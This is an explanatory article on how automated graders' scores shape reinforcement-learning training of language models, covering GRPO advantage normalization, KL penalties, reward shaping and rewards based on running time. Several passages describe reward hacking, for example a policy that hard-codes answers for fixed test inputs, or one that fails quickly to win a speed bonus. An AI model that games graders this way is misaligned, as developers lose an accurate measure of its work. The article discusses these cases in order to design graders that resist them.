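# How to design the scores of automated graders used to train language models

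## What is an automated grader, and how does its score change a model?

An automated grader is a program or trained model that scores a language model's output. Developers use graders to measure how good a model is and to train it. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then often train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The grader may be a few lines of code that check a numerical answer against the correct one, or another language model that reads the answer and assesses it. Either way, the training algorithm usually receives one number per answer.

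The model being trained is called the *policy*, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. Here, each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A *response* is one complete output of the policy to one prompt. If the policy works as an agent, running commands and reading their results, the response includes every step of the run. The *score* is the grader's output, and the *reward* is the number that the training algorithm uses after any transformation of the score. In simple set-ups the two are equal.

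### One training step

A developer might want a model to write programs that are correct and fast. One training prompt asks for a Python function that takes a list of ten thousand integers and counts the pairs that add up to a given target. The obvious solution compares every number with every other, which requires about fifty million comparisons and takes a few seconds. A better one goes through the list once, keeps a table of the numbers already checked, and finishes in milliseconds. A grader can test the function on lists with known counts, time it, and use another model to assess the code's clarity.

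The training step begins with several responses to this prompt. They differ because the policy draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Suppose the policy writes four programs and the developer is choosing between two graders. The first runs the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The second does the same but adds 0.5 if a passing program finishes within a tenth of a second. These figures are invented, but a real run uses the same arithmetic.

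| Response | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, tests and speed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, slow | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B: correct, fast | 1 | +1.00 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| C: fast, miscounts repeated numbers | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D: syntax error | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

A response's *advantage* is its reward relative to a baseline, here the mean reward of the four responses. The sign of the advantage determines whether the algorithm makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. With the tests-only grader, training pushes the policy equally towards the slow program, A, and the fast one, B, so the policy learns nothing about speed from this group. With the speed bonus, the policy still learns to prefer A to the broken programs, but training pushes it more than twice as strongly towards B. The algorithm then makes a small change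 to the model's weights and moves on to other prompts. Such training runs for thousands or even millions of batches, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### From reward to probability

The rule behind the update is the policy gradient, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992 in an algorithm with the name REINFORCE. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $J(\theta)$ for its average reward. Then

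$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights so that $y$ becomes more likely. The reward is simply the weight on that direction. The formula contains no derivative of $r$, so the grader can be a compiler or a stopwatch as easily as a neural network. For the same reason, nothing about *why* a response earned its reward reaches the policy.

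The formula gives noisy updates. If all rewards are positive, it pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones, and the larger pushes outweigh the smaller ones only over many samples. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline from the reward reduces this noise considerably. If the baseline does not depend on the response, the average update stays the same, because probabilities sum to one and a uniform push on all responses therefore cancels out.

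Older methods, above all Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trained a second network to predict the baseline, often one about as large as the policy. Zhihong Shao and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

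the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The table above uses this formula. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and had about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through them would call for some nine million scores. No team of human markers could keep up with that.

In its basic form, the formula gives every token of a response the same advantage, so if program B contains a misleading comment, training makes the comment more likely along with the good algorithm. The advantage of a response also depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Later in training, the policy might write three programs like B and one like A. Under the grader with the speed bonus, the three fast programs each get an advantage of +0.58 and the slow one gets −1.73. The slow program is as correct as before and earns the same reward of 1, but training now makes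 it less likely. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, attributes the method's effectiveness to the way normalization brings out the differences among responses to one prompt. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A score can also act only on responses that the policy produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to produce one film quotation. The reward was all-or-nothing, apart from a penalty on length. A model that had already seen the quotation in earlier training learned quickly. Versions in which the researchers had first driven the quotation's probability to nearly zero never learned it, because they never wrote it and so never received the reward.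 Among unmodified models, one that produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time succeeded after some forty steps without progress, and a smaller one that started at about 0.5% failed. Those two models also differ in size, so the altered versions are better evidence. For the pair-counting prompt, this means that a speed bonus of any size does nothing until the policy happens to write a fast program.

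Many training runs also use a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance as the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts its weight on responses that the reference model would rarely give. Training then maximizes reward minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the divergence. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and applied the penalty in the training objective, outside the reward, to avoid complicating the advantages. Clay and colleagues say the penalty keeps the language fluent and guards against responses that exploit the reward. Practice has moved away from it, though, at least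 for GRPO. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, sets $\beta$ to zero by default and describes leaving the penalty out as common. Without the penalty, no explicit term keeps the policy near its starting point, so preventing these problems depends more on the score.

### Kinds of grader

A *programmatic grader* consists of fixed code. The simplest kind checks for an exact match. One example from Hugging Face looks for the answer that the policy has placed in a box and returns 1 if it matches the stored answer exactly and 0 otherwise. A response that boxes 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2 gets 0, even though the two are equal. Unit tests are another kind. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 used both kinds, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), with boxed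 answers for mathematics and a compiler with test cases for programming exercises. A grader can also measure how long a program takes to run, but someone then has to decide how many seconds a passed test is worth.

A *learned grader* is a trained model. One type is the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have said which one they prefer. The other main type is the *judge*, a language model that takes written instructions and returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. Lambert's textbook reprints the judge prompt of MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. The judge is instructed to compare two answers, give a brief explanation, and name the better one or declare a tie, without favouring an answer for its position or length.

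Some judges compare the response with a reference answer, while others have only the prompt and their own knowledge. Checking whether a response agrees with a known result mostly requires reading, whereas judging an essay or the clarity of a program requires taste, and also knowledge that the judge may lack. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes a training stage that combined three kinds of grader: fixed rules, an earlier Qwen model that judged responses against a reference answer, and, for prompts without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. The Qwen team added the judge partly because rules reject correct answers in an unexpected format, as with 0.5 and 1/2 above.

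Both reports say that rules resist exploitation, though the Qwen team says this only of well-designed ones. The qualification is needed because a grader made of code applies its checks exactly, even when they are the wrong checks. Suppose the tests for the pair-counting prompt use the same five lists every time, and the policy learns to write a program that recognizes those lists and returns stored counts. The program passes every test and runs faster than any program that actually counts the pairs. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting a difference between the score and what the designer wanted.

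### What a practitioner specifies

Cloud companies sell this kind of training as reinforcement fine-tuning, and their manuals show that customers have to specify very little. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service for adapting OpenAI models. The customer supplies training and validation prompts, with extra fields such as the correct solution, and a single grader. That grader can be a string check that returns 0 or 1, a measure of similarity to a reference text, a judge with a prompt and a numerical range, or a Python function that takes the response and the extra fields and returns a number. The Python code runs on one processor core for at most two minutes, with 2 GB of memory and no network access. A "multigrader" combines several scores in an arithmetic expression. In the running example, the expression might be `0.7 * tests + 0.2 * speed + 0.1 * clarity`, which would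 have to capture everything the developer wants from the policy.

Amazon's version is much the same, though in a different format. In AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, the customer writes a function that returns one aggregate reward per response (0.85 in the sample output) and can also list component measurements. AWS recommends code for objective tasks and judges for subjective ones, and advises giving the best answer a clearly higher score.

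OpenAI's *Graders* guide gives more detail, although OpenAI is retiring the product. Its *Deprecations* page schedules the shutdown of graders for evaluation for 30 November 2026 and ends new fine-tuning jobs, even for active customers, on 6 January 2027. In the guide's sample judge prompt, an exact match with the reference earns 1, an answer somewhat similar in meaning earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. The score is also 0 if the judge returns something other than a number or if a Python grader crashes. A good response that triggers a bug in the grader therefore gets the same score as a bad response, and training steers the policy away from it.

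The manuals also describe two ways to detect reward hacking. Microsoft advises tracking the mean reward on both training and validation prompts, and treats a significant divergence as a warning. This catches a policy that has memorized quirks of the training set, but it can miss a trick that works on every prompt, because the same grader scores both sets and both means will rise together. OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, which costs more but adds a measure that the policy has not been trained to maximize.

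### The design problem

Training software accepts any number as a score, so it won't catch a badly designed grader. The first sample grader in Hugging Face's manual returns the length of the response in tokens, and a policy trained on it would learn to write longer responses. Another sample on the same page pairs a math grader with a programming grader but contains a labeling mistake. The programming prompts are labeled "code" in the data, while the grader checks for "coding", so neither grader ever returns a number for a programming prompt. A reader can still tell what the example is meant to do, but a policy trained with it would learn nothing from the programming prompts.

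Errors of judgement are harder to spot than slips. In the example of the four programs, a developer who cares a great deal about speed might raise the bonus from 0.5 to 2 and forget to reserve it for programs that pass the tests. The rewards for A, B, C and D become 1, 3, 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.5. Program B still gets the highest reward, as the developer intended. But C, which is fast and gives wrong counts, now has an advantage of +0.45, and A, which is slow and right, has −0.45. Training will make C more likely and A less likely, although the developer never meant to rank C above A.

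## Which changes to a score alter what the model learns?

The effect of changing a score depends on how the training algorithm transforms the rewards before using them. In the last example, raising the speed bonus from 0.5 to 2 was enough to make training discourage a correct program. But replacing 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure with 10 and −10 does not make GRPO punish failure more severely, because the policy receives exactly the same updates.

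### Constants and scale

Suppose one of four responses to a prompt passes. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO's formula gives the pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the rewards are 10, −10, −10, −10, the mean is −5 and the standard deviation is 8.66, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The second set of rewards is the first multiplied by 20 and lowered by 10. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift of 10, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 20. Any binary score therefore gives the same normalized advantages, whatever its two values, as long as a pass gets the higher one. A harsher penalty for failure changes the advantages only if there is a third outcome.

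The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If a developer adds a point to every response to a hard problem to make the policy work harder on such problems, the group's mean also rises by one and every advantage stays the same. A formatting bonus that every response in a group earns cancels in the same way. Some algorithms instead subtract the mean of a whole batch, which mixes responses to many prompts. The extra point then adds noise to the updates and cancels only on average. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a study of training with a learned baseline, points out that subtracting a batch mean can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one.

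Without the division, multiplying every reward by 20 multiplies every update by 20, much as a higher learning rate would. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and that tiny ones can make them vanish. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, cancel much of the effect of a constant factor on update size. They don't cancel its effect on the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which changes as if the penalty's weight $\beta$ had been divided by 20. With the division, and with the penalty outside the reward as in *DeepSeekMath*, multiplying the rewards doesn't change that balance, so a developer who wants the scores to outweigh the penalty has to lower $\beta$ rather than double all the scores.

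A grader can multiply scores by a factor on only some prompts. If a pass earns 2 on a hard problem and 1 on an easy one, the hard problem counts double in training, unless training divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the difference.

### The spacing of scores

A transformation that keeps the order of the scores can still change training if it changes the distances between them. The table compares the normalized advantages for four responses with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, calculated from the raw scores, their base-2 logarithms and their squares.

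| Score | Advantage | Logarithm | Advantage | Square | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.03 | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.65 | 1 | −0.45 | 4 | −0.68 |
| 4 | +0.09 | 2 | +0.45 | 16 | −0.21 |
| 8 | +1.59 | 3 | +1.34 | 64 | +1.69 |

The second-best response shows the effect most clearly. Training raises its probability only slightly under the raw scores, raises it about five times as strongly under the logarithms, and lowers it under the squares. Groups of two are an exception because the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The better response therefore gets +1 and the worse one −1 under any increasing transformation.

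The spacing between scores also affects which approach is best overall when different approaches do well on different prompts. Suppose one way of writing programs scores 4 on every prompt, while another scores 1 on half of them and 8 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If the scores are replaced by their base-2 logarithms, the first averages 2 and the second 1.5. The first is now the better choice for a policy that must use one approach on all prompts, even though the scores are still in the same order. Developers choose the spacing when they convert running time into a reward, or when they pass a reward model's output through a log-sigmoid, a curve that flattens high scores.

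### What the KL penalty does with the spacing

With a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact mix of responses that training aims for. For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

and the probabilities must sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's outputs to individual users, sets out the steps. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero:

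$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

The logarithm of the ratio is therefore $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a term that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

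Dividing the formula for one response, $a$, by the formula for another, $b$, removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Only the difference between the two rewards counts, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and multiplying them all by a factor acts like a change in $\beta$. Taking the logarithm or the square changes some differences more than others, so adjusting $\beta$ can't undo the effect. Suppose the starting policy gives the four responses in the table equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. With the raw scores, the best response ends up with 97.9% of the probability and the second-best with 1.8%. With the logarithms, they get 64% and 24%.

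The spacing between rewards has a large effect on the final mix only when the differences are comparable to $\beta$. If the formula held exactly at *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04, a difference of one point would multiply the odds of the better response by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and the speed bonus of 0.5 would favour a fast program over a slow one by a factor of about 270,000. Nearly all the probability would go to the highest-scoring responses under either spacing. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. For a single prompt with a fixed score for each response, any increasing transformation of the scores then leaves the optimum unchanged. But real runs stop well before reaching the optimum, and the spacing still affects their updates through the advantages.

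Common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also optimize objectives that only approximate the one the formula assumes, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). Two designs with the same optimum under the formula can therefore produce policies of different quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. By the formula, solving the problem $k$ times with these resets gives the same result as solving it once with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In experiments, the two methods reached equivalent scores from the reward model used in training, but the true reward, which that model only estimates, was significantly higher with the resets.

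### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

An extra reward that differs between responses usually changes which behaviour is best, but one kind of extra reward does not. That kind is useful for an agent that repairs a program over dozens of commands and otherwise learns only at the end whether it succeeded. The developer may want to reward progress along the way, such as each test that starts to pass, but the agent could then break a test, repair it and collect the reward again. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop.

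Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general remedy, potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything that has happened in the run so far. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

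$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last is added once, when the agent arrives in the state, and subtracted once, when it leaves. If finished runs have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's total on that prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Likewise, from any state $s$ in the middle of a run, the value of every possible action shifts by $-\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

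For the repair agent, the potential might be the share of tests that pass, with $\gamma$ equal to 1. Suppose the share rises from 0 to 0.4, falls to 0.2 when an edit breaks something, and reaches 1 before the agent stops. The extra rewards are +0.4, −0.2, +0.8 and, for stopping, −1, which add up to zero. Breaking a test subtracts as much reward as repairing it adds. Without the −1 for stopping, the extra rewards would add up to the share of tests passing at the end, which is partial credit and can change which policy is best.

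*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward can lead to a suboptimal policy in some environment. A developer who uses one therefore has to know something about the environment that rules this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

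The theorem applies to the best possible policy, not to how fast training finds it. A potential that tracks real progress gives useful feedback early. But if the agent can make tests pass by hard-coding their answers, the same potential rewards the first steps of an approach that will fail and subtracts that reward only later. The guarantee also doesn't cover a run that stops early or a model that cannot represent the best policy. In either case, shaping may change the policy that training ends with.

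Shaping has no effect in the basic form of GRPO. If the extra rewards are added into a single total for each response, they sum to the same constant for every response to a prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to separate steps. If the algorithm also divides the rewards at each step by their own standard deviation, the shaping terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

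### The dispute over the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the scores irrelevant within a group, but it also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. On a very easy or very hard prompt, almost all responses get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves the division out. The paper's experiment is weak evidence against the division, because it also removed a second term, which divides by the length of the response, and its main result was that incorrect responses became much shorter.

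For binary scores the size of the bias is known exactly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the update is

$$\sigma \left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that make the passing and the failing responses more likely. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight with four passes, the factor is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. With one pass, it is 0.33 or 0.11. So, for the same difference in direction, a lone success produces a smaller update than an even split in both cases. The division raises it from 44% to 66% of the size.

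*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes this effect as a change of goal. If $p$ is the probability of passing a prompt, training without the division maximizes the average of $p$. Training with it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, setting aside the KL penalty and GRPO's limits on large updates. Both averages are highest when the policy always passes every prompt, but the second goal weights a small gain in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy passes half the time and about 4.6 for one that it passes 5% or 95% of the time.

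In practice, the shift is modest with binary scores and small groups. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the training signal that comes from problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90%, from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, that share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the factor $1/\sigma$ in training runs with groups of eight and found it about 17% larger for a set of hard prompts than for easy ones. The hard prompts were at a disadvantage mainly because all the responses to a prompt so often got the same reward. They contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy prompts.

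Extra weight on hard prompts may also be desirable. In the simulation, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated prompt had its own one-parameter policy, so learning one prompt could not help or harm performance on another. The division also at least doubles the update from any mixed group of binary scores, so this comparison depends on the learning rate chosen for each method.

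Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They show that where rewards vary little, the objective curves less as the weights change, so a longer step is safe. The division lengthens the step there and shortens it where the curvature can be high. Their proof that this speeds up training assumes that updates for different prompts do not interfere, but they found that interference grew during real runs. In tests on school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division for 300 steps scored about 3 percentage points higher on the easier problems and 7 points higher on the harder ones than the same model trained without it. For a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training set, the difference was within the variation between runs.

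Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the difficulty bias, since all prompts in the batch share one factor. But as the policy masters the training set, the rewards become nearly identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. *Part I* found that removing the standard deviation from batch normalization made training on easy problems more stable and made little difference on hard ones. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, removing batch normalization likewise improved results on validation prompts. Yet *Part I* got its best results by combining the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation, while Ge and colleagues found the group's own standard deviation better in their smaller model. The studies used different models and data, so neither result settles which standard deviation is better for other runs.

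*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in groups with both passes and failures, correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, with or without the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division adds another bias when the policy has to state probabilities, pushing them towards overconfidence.

The case against dividing by $\sigma$ is stronger for graded scores. With binary scores and groups of eight, $1/\sigma$ always lies between 2 and about 3, but with graded scores it has no upper limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both have normalized advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If a judge's scores vary by 0.05 from one reading to the next, the differences in the second group may be only noise, yet they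 will affect training as much as those in the first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this for GRPO, with a lower bound on the error of a prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In the experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, replacing the division with a fixed factor of 6 led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

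*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) reports the opposite for another kind of graded score, where the division worked better than either a fixed factor or none. The rewards had different scales in different traffic scenes, so a small difference in one scene could matter as much as a large one in another. The two findings are compatible. When one scale applies to every prompt, a narrow spread usually means that the responses are about equally good, and the division discards that information. Less is lost if the scale varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, because the spread then contains little information about how much the responses differ in quality.

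## How is a cost turned into a reward?

A grader turns a cost into a reward by applying some function that falls as the cost rises, and the choice of function determines how the policy treats risk. Suppose a program takes 1 second and the policy can write either of two replacements. Program A always runs in 0.5 seconds. Program B takes 1 second on half of the inputs and 0.25 seconds on the other half. If the grader scores each run separately, six plausible functions give these average rewards:

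| Reward for a run of $t$ seconds | Program A | Program B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated time, $-t$ | −0.5 | −0.625 | A |
| Speed-up, $1/t$ | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Log speed-up, $\log_2(1/t)$ | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Speed-up, capped at 2 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 if $t \le 0.6$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 if $t \le 0.3$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

Program B is 0.25 seconds faster than A on half of the inputs and 0.5 seconds slower on the other half. If the reward is negated time, these differences are worth +0.25 and −0.5. If it is the speed-up, they are worth +2 and −1, because $1/t$ rises steeply as $t$ approaches zero. If it is based on the logarithm of time, they cancel out, because B halves the time on half of the inputs and doubles it on the other half.

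The right function depends on how running time matters when the program is used. A company that runs the program a million times a day pays for total processor time, and A costs it a fifth less. A service whose users leave after 0.3 seconds benefits from B but not from A.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the grader averages the times before transforming them. B then has an average time of 0.625 seconds and a speed-up of 1.6, against 2 for A, and no decreasing function of average time ranks B first. The choice of function still affects whether the policy learns to gamble between responses. Suppose it can either write a 0.5-second program every time or take an even chance between a 1-second and a 0.25-second program. With a reward of $1/t$, the gamble has the higher expected reward, 2.5 against 2.

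### The functions and how they fail

The simplest option is to use negated time, multiplied by a weight that acts as a price per second. This suits a developer who pays for computing time by the second. But a 10% saving on a job of 100 seconds then counts a thousand times as much as a 10% saving on a job of 0.1 seconds, unless the algorithm divides by each group's standard deviation. The grader also needs a time limit, because a program that hangs would otherwise have an unlimited negative score. Many graders give 0 for a failure, so if a correct program scores $-t$, every correct program scores below every failed one.

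The ratio to a reference, $t_{\mathrm{ref}}/t$, has no unit, and a value of 1 means no change on any problem. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Its weakness as a reward is that it has no upper limit. The trained model reached an average speed-up of 3.12 on 250 tasks, but the median was 1.42 and the maximum 120, so a few tasks account for much of the average. One faulty measurement can also distort the advantages within a group of responses. Suppose four responses have measured speed-ups of 1, 1.1, 1.3 and 18, and the 18 is a timing error. GRPO's formula gives them advantages of −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and +1.73, so training discourages a real improvement of 30%.

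The logarithm, $\log(t_{\mathrm{ref}}/t)$, reduces this effect and increases the reward by the same amount each time $t$ is halved. The reference time only adds a constant for each prompt, which GRPO cancels, so a developer using GRPO can simplify the reward to $-\log t$. The drawback is that cutting the time from 2 milliseconds to 1 raises the reward as much as cutting it from 2 hours to 1, although the first difference may be only timer jitter.

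Clipping sets a maximum reward, as in $\min(t_{\mathrm{ref}}/t,\, k)$. It also removes any reward for speed-ups beyond $k$, so $k$ has to be higher than the speed-ups the developer wants. Clipping does less to limit the effect of a faulty reading if the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation. With a cap of 3, the four advantages above become −0.74, −0.61, −0.37 and +1.72, so the faulty reading still gets the only positive one. Li and colleagues instead clip after standardizing, at 1.5 standard deviations in either direction. They justify this number by calling a speed-up of 1.5 times significant, but a speed-up ratio is not a number of standard deviations.

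A percentile replaces the time with the response's rank among reference solutions to the same problem. It always lies between 0 and 1, so even a wildly wrong time measurement can't score higher than first place. However, the grader needs many reference solutions, timed under the same conditions as the response. Ranks also ignore how much faster one solution is than another. Passing ten solutions whose times differ by a hundredth of a second raises the score more than halving the time without passing any, and a response that already beats the best reference gains nothing by getting faster.

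A budget gives 1 if $t \le L$ and 0 otherwise, which suits tasks with a real deadline. If all the responses to a prompt fall on the same side of the limit, the group provides no training signal, and timing noise can decide whether a program near the limit passes. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, simulated the effect of timing noise on pairs of programs, one of them 20% slower on average. When the tests were short and the timer added a random delay of fixed size, a time limit identified the faster program barely better than chance, whatever limit they chose. Picking the program that ran faster on more of the tests was clearly more accurate.

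A developer may also know the acceptable average cost without knowing what price per second would achieve it. The aim is then to maximize the average reward subject to a limit $d$ on the average cost $c$. Training uses $r - \lambda c$ as the reward and adjusts the price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{c} - d)\right),$$

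where $\bar{c}$ is the batch's average cost and $\eta$ a small step size. If the limit is 2 seconds, the batch averages 3 and $\eta$ is 0.05, the price rises by 0.05. It falls again once the average is below the limit, and reaches zero if the limit makes no difference. Josef Dai and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where the reward was a learned score for helpfulness and the cost a learned score for harmfulness.

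Such a limit holds only on average, so a few responses may take 20 seconds if the rest are quick. The multiplier $\lambda$ also adjusts only after the cost has changed, which can make the cost swing above and below the limit. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the $\lambda c$ term, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, and lowering it no longer weakens the push toward lower cost on those prompts.

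### Why cheap failures need a gate

The response that uses the fewest resources is usually one that doesn't do the task, such as a program that exits immediately. Adding a speed score to a correctness score rewards such failures, as the careless speed bonus did with the four programs. If the policy seldom solves the problem, failing quickly may be the easiest way for it to get reward. The usual remedy is a gate, a condition that must hold before any other credit counts. For example, an incorrect program gets −1, whatever its speed, and a correct one gets between 0 and 1, depending on its speed.

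A penalty for each step of an agent's run creates the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of repairing a program if it works for another 50 steps, success earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.005. Continuing adds 0.2 on average and subtracts 0.25, so the policy that maximizes reward gives up. With any penalty above 0.004 per step, that policy abandons every task of this kind, even if the developer would gladly have paid for the attempt. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, because the total penalty depends on the length of the run.

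With GRPO, even a tiny penalty per step can have this effect. If four runs all fail, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps, their rewards differ only in the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty per step is 0.005 or 0.000005. On problems that it cannot yet solve, the policy therefore learns only to fail sooner. Penalizing only successful runs avoids this, and a fixed maximum number of steps can limit the resources that failed runs use.

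### An experiment with running time

Chambon and colleagues tested many of these designs on competitive programming problems. The policy had to write a complete Python program in one attempt, without seeing any timings. They first found that the usual tests are unsuitable for measuring speed, because programs ran for only 0.088 seconds on average and a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could decide which of two programs looked faster. They cite an earlier project, PIE, where timing identical code twice produced spurious speed-ups of 1.91 times.

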